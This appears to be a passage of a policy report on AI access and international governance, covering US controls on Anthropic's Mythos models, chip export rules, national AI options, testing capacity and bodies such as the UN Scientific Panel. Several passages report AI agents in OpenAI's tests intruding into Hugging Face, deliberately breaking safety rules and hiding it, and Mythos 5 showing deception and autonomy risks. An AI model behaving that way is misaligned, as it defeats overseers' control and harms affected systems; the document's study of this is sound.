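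Neehar Pathare, who runs the Indian security company 63SATS Cybertech, said firms without Mythos would take weeks to repair flaws they could otherwise fix in hours, but he offered no measurements. The new models were three days old when the order came, and users could fall back on Anthropic's older ones, so the suspension probably did little lasting damage. A similar order could do far more harm once hospitals and banks had built their systems around a single model. Some might not know they depended on it. National Law Review points out that a company's internal tools can send requests to a model automatically, so its staff would have to track down each connection.

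The United Arab Emirates asked to take part in the decision. Its assistant foreign minister for advanced technology, Omran Sharaf, told Axios that including trusted partners would let countries apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

### The security case for limiting access

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. If defenders get such a model first, they can repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool for finding them. In the PHP emergency in October, attackers made millions of attempts on the first day, which shows how much a head start matters. This is a strong reason to restrict Mythos to organisations that protect widely used software.

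Officials may also have good reason to act before they know all the facts. They may need days to find out whether a jailbreak is minor, and a short suspension while experts check is like grounding an aircraft after a crash. In June the check took just over two weeks and ended with a technical fix.

The form of the order is harder to defend. It separated users by nationality, although an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak as a foreign one. It also cut off foreign defenders along with possible attackers. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that restrictions on foreign access extend to AI safety institutes outside the United States, which weakens the evidence that countries would need in a shared crisis. Britain's institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the release. Chatham House adds that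 blocking a model just before release doesn't slow frontier development, and that the developer can meanwhile keep using the model internally.

Even people who accept the need for limits objected to the process. John Coleman, a lawyer at an American free-speech organisation, told Reuters that nobody knew how officials had chosen the approved companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but did not want the government "picking the customers". Anthropic thinks governments should be able to block unsafe models, but under a transparent process set out in law and grounded in technical facts, and a letter with no technical details fell far short of that.

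### What replaced the controls

Access remained conditional after the order ended. An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary scheme in which developers offer their strongest models to the government up to 30 days before release. After lobbying, officials reportedly cut this period from 90 days, according to Chatham House. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners whose details it had shared with the authorities, although the government had only requested this. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome for Anthropic as much the same as before the order, but with closer government testing.

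Anthropic had planned to extend Glasswing to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and the programme continued after the controls ended. But Axios reports that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access when it sees fit. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey still described Europe's best cyber capability as something that a private company grants and a foreign government can revoke. According to *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026), the European Commission similarly concedes in its action plan of 7 July that developers outside the EU build most frontier capabilities and that opaque processes often determine who gets them.

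At their June summit, members of the G7 group of wealthy democracies discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced models. The scheme would give the countries in it more certainty. Chatham House expects it would also increase fears of a cybersecurity gap among countries left out, and few poor countries would be likely to qualify.

### Chips and the abandoned tiers

A country that wants to train its own models needs chips, and the United States influences who gets those too. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. It also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025).

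The framework sorted countries into three tiers according to how far Washington trusted them. The most favoured were 18 partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the EU. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, by the law firm Wiley, lists them as the places to which officials would approve exports of model weights by default. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect refusal. Most of the world fell in between, including India, Kenya, Poland and the United Arab Emirates. Under a system outlined in National Law Review, each country in this middle tier had an allocation of processing power equal to roughly 50,000 H100 chips through 2027.

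The cap was far above what Kenya could afford, but it would have constrained India and the Gulf states. The framework would also have treated European Union members differently, with fewer limits on a data centre in Germany than on one in Poland. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework.

Since then Washington has relied on older licensing rules and individual deals. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised one Emirati and one Saudi company to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. In January 2026 it began to review sales to China of the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip, case by case instead of refusing them by default. Buyers have to meet security conditions, and China's share can't exceed a set proportion of American sales. Nvidia's more advanced chips remained off limits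 to China under that rule.

The abandoned tiers treated countries unequally, but they were published, so a government could plan around its allocation. Individual deals favour countries with money, cheap energy or something else Washington wants. Relying on imported chips is still less risky than relying on a hosted model, because access to a hosted model can end in an evening, as it did with Fable. If the United States stopped selling chips to India, the machines already there would keep working, though they would gradually fall behind.

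### Four ways to get capable AI

Non-frontier states can use American models, run Chinese open-weight ones, build their own with partners or seek shared capacity through the United Nations. A country can combine several of these options. The table gives a rough comparison.

| Option | Cost | What a state gains | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use American models | Low at first, with continuing fees | The best performance on sale | Washington or the developer can end access |
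| Run Chinese open-weight models | Servers and skilled staff | A copy nobody else can switch off | Later models may stay closed; the user has to manage safety |
| Join a bridge-power partnership | Tens of billions of dollars across the group | A shared model and a say in its training | The group falls behind or its members disagree |
| Use capacity from a UN fund | Little for recipients | Training and modest computing power | The money doesn't arrive |

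American models suit most everyday uses, as long as the buyer can switch to another supplier. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that, after the June order, Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute argued that Europe can't compete with models such as Mythos and should secure access through contracts, tied to data-centre investment and backed by trade threats. That could work for a bloc as large as the EU, but the promise would have to come from the US government, because a contract with Anthropic could not have overridden the Commerce Department's order. Malawi doesn't have enough trade leverage over the US to use this approach.

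Open-weight models avoid the risk of sudden withdrawal, but how much performance a country gives up by using them is less clear. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts their lag behind closed models at about three months for some capabilities in one passage and at more than six months in another. Either lag would matter little to a clinic that needs reliable translation, but it could leave a bank vulnerable if its attackers had a newer model than its defenders.

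Developers could also stop releasing open models. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press them to withhold weights once the models become dangerous enough, which could happen in Beijing as easily as in Washington. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned after the June order that nobody should count on companies to keep giving their models away. A country that relies on open weights therefore needs a plan in case its supplier stops publishing them.

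### Could the bridge powers build a model together?

Abecassis and colleagues, who come from universities and research organisations in several countries, propose a blueprint for bridge powers to develop a frontier model jointly. Training costs the same however many people later use the model, so members could split the cost. The blueprint projects that the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, while the cost of the computing cluster used for it will rise from $5.7 billion to $20.6 billion.

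The partners would start far behind. According to the blueprint, the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 specialised chips each, which were expected by 2027, according to the blueprint. Together they would be far larger than xAI's Colossus cluster was in March 2025. But the EU's commitments of just over €20 billion would pay for only about one leading cluster at 2028 prices.

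The blueprint estimates that 87 of the world's 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This includes people who grew up in Toronto or Chennai and now work in California, so the figure is much larger than the number a partnership could hire. Citation counts are also a poor measure of who can manage a training run on 100,000 chips.

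Abecassis and colleagues argue that good design can partly make up for smaller budgets, and give the French company Mistral and China's DeepSeek as examples. However, Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said in June 2026 that Mistral had "fallen far behind" over the previous two years, which makes it an awkward example. He also said that Germany lacked both large data centres and enough power generation.

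Distributed training, a newer technique, could ease the shortage of suitable sites. Data centres in different countries work on the same model, so no single site needs all the chips or electricity. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who both contributed to the blueprint, think this makes a partnership more practical, but they concede that nobody has demonstrated the most promising methods at the scale of the largest models. Europe would still have only about a tenth as much computing power as the United States to share out, and would still buy its chips from abroad.

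India would be a valuable partner but has not committed to building frontier models. Its government has chosen 12 companies to develop domestic models, according to Outlook Business' *US Blocks Foreign Access to Advanced AI Models*. One of them, Sarvam AI, was reportedly seeking $300 million, a little over a quarter of what a single leading training run is projected to cost this year. Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the technology company Infosys, argues that India would gain more from useful applications. Experts quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate* think closing the gap in computing power would take tens of billions of dollars and several years of support.

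A partnership could plausibly produce a good model somewhat behind the frontier, under rules its members had agreed on. It would do little for Kenya or Bangladesh unless the members opened it to them. Members would need a binding promise that no host government could cut off the others in a crisis, as India cut off vaccine exports in 2021.

### The proposed UN fund

Poor countries have more to gain from the Global Fund for AI that the United Nations has proposed. In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. The blueprint estimates about the same cost for a single leading cluster in 2025. If the fund were divided equally among 130 countries, each would get about $23 million. At the price xAI paid for Colossus, that would buy about 650 chips if a country spent nothing on electricity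 or staff.

A cluster that small could run open-weight models and adapt them to local languages, but it could not train a frontier model. Regional centres would make better use of the money because several countries could share the machines and the specialists who maintain them.

The fund would depend on voluntary contributions, so donors could change their minds, as they can with nuclear technical assistance and vaccine donations. At the General Assembly in September 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo was still calling for a fund to build capacity. Until donors commit money for several years at a time, a health ministry would be unwise to build a testing team that depends on the fund.

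### What does a tester need?

Testing a model takes access to it, specialists, computing power and suitable data. An ordinary account is enough to check how a chatbot translates medical advice. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers need a version with its safeguards turned off, because otherwise they may measure only how well the safeguards work. They may also need records of how the model reached its answers.

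A shortage of staff is often the main limit on a country's ability to test models. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. Most countries could not assemble such a group for one model, let alone for every new release.

Local tests cost much less. Suppose a health ministry asked a chatbot 5,000 medical questions ten times each. At 1 cent an answer, the 50,000 answers would cost $500. If a nurse checked one answer in ten and spent two minutes on each, checking would take 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work. The ministry would need good questions and medical staff fluent in the local language far more than chips.

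Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records an example of what such staff might catch, given by Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation at an event in New Delhi in February 2026. In some local languages, the expression for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so an AI system could miss an emergency. A general benchmark in textbook English would not contain the phrase, and neither would a direct translation of that benchmark.

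### The international network of institutes

Government testers began working together in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The founding members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not among them. Members compare methods and run joint tests, coordinated by the United Kingdom. The network can't compel a developer to hand over a model or delay a release.

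In its second joint exercise, which Singapore led in 2025, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards, known as jailbreaks. People and an AI system both judged the answers. On average, the safeguards worked slightly less well outside English, and they were weakest against jailbreaks. The AI judge sometimes disagreed with the human reviewers. Automated marking would make tests in hundreds of languages affordable, but a country that relied on it without checking the results could mistake unsafe answers for safe ones.

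The ten languages behind the average all have enough speakers, written material and institutional support for a government team to work on them. The average is therefore a very poor guide to Tigrinya, where translation errors have been far worse than a slight dip in performance. The exercise did show that a country with little computing power can contribute something its partners lack, since Kenya took part in a test that needed Swahili speakers.

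A third exercise, later in 2025, looked at AI agents, which can leak data or commit fraud through their actions as well as their answers. Its main aim was to improve testing methods. Testers have to check every step an agent takes, which requires more staff and computing power than marking answers to questions. As developers sell more agents, small testing teams may find it harder to keep up.

At the New Delhi event, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, called his country the network's only member from the global South. Singapore, also a member, could dispute this because it belongs to the Group of 77 developing countries at the United Nations. But its wealth and technical capacity mean it doesn't represent countries like Malawi or Bangladesh well. So most of the countries where developers test their systems least have no government body in the network.

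### Researchers in the global South

The meeting in New Delhi launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a group of research and civil society organisations that aims to fill part of this gap. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras in India, ITS Rio in Brazil, and the Global Center on AI Governance. Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, said that many countries in the South were unlikely to have their own safety institute soon, but that local organisations could notice failures that laboratory tests miss.

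The network announced five projects: multilingual benchmarks, a classification of gender-related harms for incident reports, guidelines for public procurement, better evaluation methods, and tests of AI for health workers. The procurement guidelines may have the quickest effect, because a ministry with no power to make a company in California test its chatbot in Chichewa can still refuse to buy the chatbot until someone has tested it in that language.

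One speaker, Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant, complained that there was "no penalty of not being safe". Losing a government contract would be a penalty, even in a country with weak AI laws. The penalty would be larger if neighbouring countries used the same guidelines, because the company would risk several contracts at once.

The need is much greater than any one group can meet. Masakhane, a project on African languages, works on about 50 of the more than 2,000. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras warned that several safety networks were starting at once and should coordinate. The new network also has no legal right to see inside a closed model. Abhishek Singh, who leads India's AI programme, said major developers had committed at the same summit to sharing data on how people use their models and to measuring performance in more languages. Those commitments would help if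 the companies gave the researchers data detailed enough to reveal failures in a particular language or clinic.

### Does access improve safety?

Wider access to a model mostly increases adoption. Whether it also makes anyone safer depends on who uses the model and for what. A bank's security team can use Mythos to repair flaws before criminals find them. If a ministry buys 10,000 subscriptions to Fable, its staff may work faster, but they won't learn whether the model gives bad advice in the local language.

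Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey go further and argue that even the best access for defenders does not reduce the dangers of the technology itself. They point out that Mythos 5, the model Europe was anxious to regain, behaved alarmingly during cyber testing in July 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute said the behaviour was the first time it had seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. They conclude that safety depends on choices made during training and testing, and that countries give up those choices if they only buy finished models.

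The example also supports a narrower kind of access, for testing. Testers had to work with Mythos to see how it behaved, and the British institute could do so without Britain training a frontier model. A fault found in testing gives other governments a reason to delay using the model and shows the developer what to fix, though testing alone doesn't correct it.

A bridge-power partnership would give its members direct influence over training, but it could make the world either more or less safe. The partners might show that a developer can compete while testing more carefully, or they might become another competitor that neglects safety to catch up. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey accept that a partnership would not automatically favour safety. If the protection from pre-deployment testing is limited by the least careful frontier developer, a new developer could weaken it by being careless but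 could not strengthen it by being careful.

For most non-frontier states, a reliable right to test would probably do more for safety than a right to every new model. It would also be easier for Washington to grant, because it would cover far fewer people. Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of potential users, but a few dozen vetted specialists could examine a restricted model on the developer's computers, where they couldn't copy its weights. The order of 12 June had no exemption even for allied governments' testers. Adding one to any future order would let them keep looking for dangerous behaviour while everyone else waited for access.

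## Which international bodies now join the two groups, and what can they do?

The bodies in which frontier and non-frontier states meet can assess research, host discussions and publish principles, but no worldwide body can require a developer to submit a frontier model for testing. Most of these bodies are less than two years old, and none has the full support of both frontier states. The United States voted against the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, while China takes part in the UN's work but has also founded its own organisation.

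### The Scientific Panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that the panel's 40 members come from 37 countries. They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), allows at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation, excludes UN employees and requires members to disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

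The Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. According to the UN (2026), the American representative called the Panel and its companion forum a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Despite US opposition, the appointed members include two American experts, whom IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists among the nominees. Ukraine abstained and questioned the independence of the Russian nominee, who it said had a managing role at a state-owned bank. The United Kingdom supported the Panel but asked the members to publish how they would use evidence and settle disagreements.

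The Panel is only allowed to synthesize existing research on non-military AI. It publishes an annual report and briefs on particular subjects, all of which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can't demand access to a model or a company's records, or an interview with an engineer. Its findings don't need UN approval, whereas governments approve the main summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line and can soften unwelcome conclusions. Ressa told reporters that the AI panel includes only findings with broad scientific consensus. That makes its reports hard to dismiss, but may delay their coverage of new dangers.

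The Panel has very little money. The General Assembly told the UN secretariat to support it from existing resources and invited governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. The UN must make these contributions public. Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI* reported that the UN office responsible had secured only a handful of posts, and called for clear criteria for vetting outside funds. Vetting matters because a frontier developer could legally help pay for a body that assesses its products, and publishing the donation would reveal the conflict of interest without removing it.

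On 21 September 2026, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, the Panel published its first brief. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio explains that researchers had long warned of three conditions that could lead to it: the system has a goal its makers didn't intend, it is capable of pursuing that goal, and its environment allows it to do so. All three conditions were present in OpenAI's tests.

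The Panel's immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It is more worried that current training methods can give agents unintended aims, which lead them to deliberately break safety rules and hide it. Better isolation of test computers would deal with the first problem but might not deal with the second, because a more capable agent could understand the new safeguards and plan around them. The Panel doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen.

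The Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, on METR's investigation and on wider research. The brief is therefore not a second independent inquiry, and the Panel could not fill the gaps that OpenAI's limits left in METR's work.

The brief's most useful point for non-frontier states is that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. An agent's intrusion into an Australian website and a similar one in Thailand could look like unrelated local problems until somebody compared them. But nobody has to send the Panel incident reports, so it can't make the comparison. It reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle such risks and leaves governments to choose. WAM (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres has encouraged experts from frontier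 laboratories and AI safety institutes to engage with the Panel. Their engagement would help only if they brought evidence that companies hadn't already published.

### The Global Dialogue

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to every UN member state. It lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. Delegations from 163 countries came to the first session, held in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. If the 163 delegations had divided two eight-hour days equally, each would have had less than six minutes to speak.

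Much of the discussion took place before the Dialogue, during months of consultations held by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, note that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. That is an improvement for countries that had no part in earlier talks on AI. They also regret the absence of the United States, whose policies shape what many smaller countries do.

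The co-chairs then wrote a summary, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces in part. They saw four areas of emerging agreement:

- AI holds significant promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
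- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Few governments would object to these points, and the summary is not binding because it is the co-chairs' own account of the meeting. Guterres had asked for more, naming safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as priorities, according to IISD (2026). He also called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them, according to a UN transcript. Capacity is prominent among the four areas of agreement, but red lines and verification are absent.

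According to IT-Online (2026), Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, wanted the Dialogue to start "transforming artificial intelligence into a global public good" while ensuring safety by design and human oversight. He applied the term "public good" to AI itself, not just to its safety. Governments could agree to treat safety as a public good without settling the much harder question of who owns the models.

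The meeting's main idea about method is a "Dialogue of Dialogues", in which the UN would connect the summits, networks and regional groups that already deal with AI. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had already used the phrase in Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*, where officials said the Global Dialogue should complement existing initiatives instead of centralising them. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concedes that this approach can't counter American and Chinese dominance, but argues it could help other countries strengthen their collective position through shared safety baselines and compatible technical systems.

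For example, if ten groups of countries each designed their own form for reporting AI incidents, they would need 45 separate conversions to exchange reports, one for each pair of groups. With a common form, each group would need only one conversion. The Dialogue could help governments agree on such a form without any new legal powers, but it couldn't make developers fill it in.

The next session, in New York on 3–4 May 2027, has a harder task. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. Member states would have to accept that text, so it should carry more weight than the Geneva summary, though it still won't be a treaty. The text will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology, during the Assembly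 session that begins in September 2027. Governments may also decide then whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue, so both bodies have little more than a year to show results.

Aneja and Gupta suggest that the Dialogue use that time to separate questions that need more discussion from harms that researchers have already documented. For the documented harms, it would set clear expectations of companies and governments, including mandatory disclosure. They also want permanent regional forums and practical tools such as procurement standards. Mandatory disclosure would be the hardest of these to achieve, because the Dialogue has no authority to impose it.

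### The AI summits

A series of summits had brought governments together before the UN created either body. Each summit's host government decides whom to invite, and the summits have no permanent secretariat, budget or power to enforce what participants sign.

The United Kingdom held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to Deseret News (2023), 28 countries signed a declaration on identifying the risks of AI, including possible "catastrophic" harm from frontier systems. They supported an inclusive network of scientific research and called on developers to take responsibility for their products. Both the United States and China signed. Computer Weekly reports that the declaration also covered human rights, fairness and privacy.

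In Seoul in May 2024, ministers focused on severe risks and agreed that frontier AI might help people outside governments develop or use chemical or biological weapons. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists 27 countries and the European Union as signatories, including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and the United States, but not China.

France broadened the agenda of its AI Action Summit in February 2025 to include jobs, public benefits and the environment. Norway joined a coalition there to make AI's energy use more sustainable (Norway's Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance, *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI*, 2025). China signed the summit's main statement, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

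India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The first summit had "Safety" in its name, which later summits replaced with "Action" and then "Impact". The change partly reflects what non-frontier states wanted, since many of them worry more about electricity, languages and public services than about losing control of a model. It also suited frontier developers, because a promise to spread AI's benefits constrains them less than a promise to delay a release.

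Safety remained on the agenda. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) reports that in New Delhi, Bengio warned digital ministers about autonomous agents that could work for long periods, use credentials and the internet, and interact with one another. Five months later, OpenAI's agents did all of this at Hugging Face. The summit brought the warning to ministers but gave them no power to inspect OpenAI's tests.

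The summits' most lasting results are the network of AI safety institutes and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with its predecessors. The report overlaps with the UN Panel's work, and Bengio leads both. The report goes deeper into the risks of general-purpose AI, whereas the Panel also covers opportunities and has a mandate from the General Assembly. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes how civil society groups carried some proposals from New Delhi into the UN Dialogue. A dialogue of dialogues would work in roughly the same way.

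### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China's new organisation is based on a treaty, unlike the summits and the UN Dialogue. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026)). They included Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also names Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, bringing the total to at least 37. They were Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)).

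The organisation is independent of the UN, though Guterres attended the signing. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presents it as a response to the global South's calls to close the digital divide and as a platform for cooperation on innovation. These aims match the demands for access and voice that many governments made at the General Assembly, but demands for protection from frontier AI get less attention.

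The foreign ministry's announcement mentions no budget, voting rules or power to inspect a developer. Members can already download and test China's open-weight models. A right to examine the strongest Chinese models before release, or to see a developer's incident records, would be new. If China offered Tanzania and Pakistan such a right, they would have more access than any American developer gives them now, and American refusals would be harder to defend. The conference where governments signed the agreement has so far produced two action plans, one on cooperation and development and the other on ethical governance, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

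A body founded by China and based in Shanghai may find it hard to criticise Chinese companies, as an American-led body might with American ones. Members could reduce this problem by choosing the testers jointly and publishing the results, including unfavourable ones.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On the day the Panel published its brief, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). At launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries supported it, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The signatories included Finland's president and prime minister and the president of the European Commission.

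The signatories make three requests:

| Addressed to | Request |
|---|---|
| Companies | Transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks |
| Governments and regional organisations | Common standards, shared reports of serious incidents, and access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation in all regions |
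| UN member states | Building on existing mechanisms and exploring an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds |

The Call's three requests come close to a tiered division of work. The developer runs the tests because it has the model, governments exchange incident reports because no country sees them all, and a global institution handles verification because states won't just trust each other's promises. Stubb and Støre don't use the language of public goods. All three requests can proceed at once, since they don't suggest finishing the local work before starting on the global institution. This suits fast-moving risks better than a "local first" sequence would.

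Its weakest point is the word "mandatory". The signatories ask companies for mandatory testing, but a company can't impose a legal duty on itself, and the second request doesn't explicitly ask governments to impose one. A developer could publish a protocol, call its own tests mandatory and change them the following year. The signatories could fix this by making independent testing a condition of selling a model in their countries. The European Union, with its AI Act, is best placed to do so.

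"Sufficient access" is also open to interpretation. It could mean an ordinary account, the model with its safeguards off, or the employee-like access that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested for independent evaluators, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. An evaluator with an ordinary account would probably have missed what went wrong at OpenAI, because the agents were working inside the company's own tests.

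The third request would create a fairly modest institution that could "convene states" after a model crossed a threshold. The signatories don't propose letting it stop the model's training or release. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call isn't binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. Somebody would also have to detect that a model had crossed a threshold. If only the developer could measure this, states would meet only when the developer chose to report it.

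For Kenya or Moldova, the promise of scientific capacity and trusted evaluation in all regions may be the most valuable part. It is also the least concrete, because the signatories name no donor, amount or deadline. They also don't mention compensation for victims or specify who would be accountable if any of the three requests were not carried out. A full tiered framework would have to add all of this.

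Eleven of the 20 countries are in Europe. Kenya and South Africa signed for their own security and development reasons, and Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates also joined, but no Latin American or South Asian government did. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing at launch, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Of the most obvious bridge powers, only Germany and Canada signed. Kazakhstan had also signed the agreement in Shanghai, so a country can evidently join both.

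The initiative has since attracted more governments. Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026) reports that leaders from 31 countries joined an online meeting about the Call on 28 October. Romania, which had not signed at launch, took part and offered to share its experience in thematic groups. Attending the meeting did not make a country a signatory, and neither frontier state has endorsed the text.

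France followed with its own appeal. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron brought together governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the developers promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations would cover misuse and loss of control, and a public directory would list the non-sensitive results. This partly meets the Call's first request, with the advantage that the companies themselves signed. A ministry in Lusaka could consult the directory before buying a model. But the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, and companies would presumably have a large say in which results counted as sensitive.

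The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, joined the French meeting and plans to put AI at the forefront of the United Kingdom's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, so it is a useful place to seek their agreement, but most non-frontier states aren't members. On 12 November, Britain and Norway said they would share testing methods and look for ways their international initiatives could reinforce each other, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Britain could therefore help carry out parts of the Call without endorsing it.

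### Does the UN entrench the concentration it warns of?

McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that the UN is working against itself. Its Scientific Panel warns that a few companies and countries control AI, while the UN encourages every country to adopt the technology quickly. Poorer countries need private investment to do that, and much of the money and equipment would come from the companies that already dominate the market. A country could build a data centre through a domestic firm and still depend on Nvidia for chips, Microsoft or Amazon for cloud services and OpenAI for models.

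McNeil applies the argument to the proposed UN fund for AI capacity. If technology companies contributed computing time, models and training instead of money, recipients would learn to use those companies' products and might find it costly to switch later. In a related objection, Aneja and Gupta criticise the assumption that more access to AI is always desirable, because it leaves out who profits and whether AI is the right tool for a particular development problem.

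McNeil faults the Panel for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control over AI, but its mandate forbids it to prescribe policy, so it can't reasonably answer for that part of his criticism. He accepts that the UN can't pass binding resolutions to redistribute this control. In principle the Security Council can bind member states on matters of peace and security, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

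Defenders of the UN can also point out that it does not promise access alone will close the gap. In a United Nations statement on the Panel's first report, Gill warned that AI can leave communities "dependent on systems built without them in mind" where institutions and skills are lacking. The co-chairs in Geneva similarly called for capacity as well as access. Refusing help would not free a country from foreign technology, because its hospitals and businesses would probably keep buying American or Chinese models, with even fewer people able to check them.

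Which side is right depends largely on how donors provide the help. Suppose a health ministry received $1 million. If the money came as credit for one company's cloud service, then once the credit ran out the ministry would have to pay that company or move its systems. If the ministry used the money to train nurses and engineers to test medical chatbots, they could test any company's product and give the ministry a reason to reject a bad one. McNeil's criticism is much stronger against the first kind of aid than the second. A fund could reduce the danger by accepting cash rather than credit from technology companies, or by requiring that recipients be able to switch suppliers.

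### Which tasks have a body?

| Task | International body | What it can do now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing | UN Scientific Panel; *International AI Safety Report* | Publish reviews of existing research | Its own access to models and company records |
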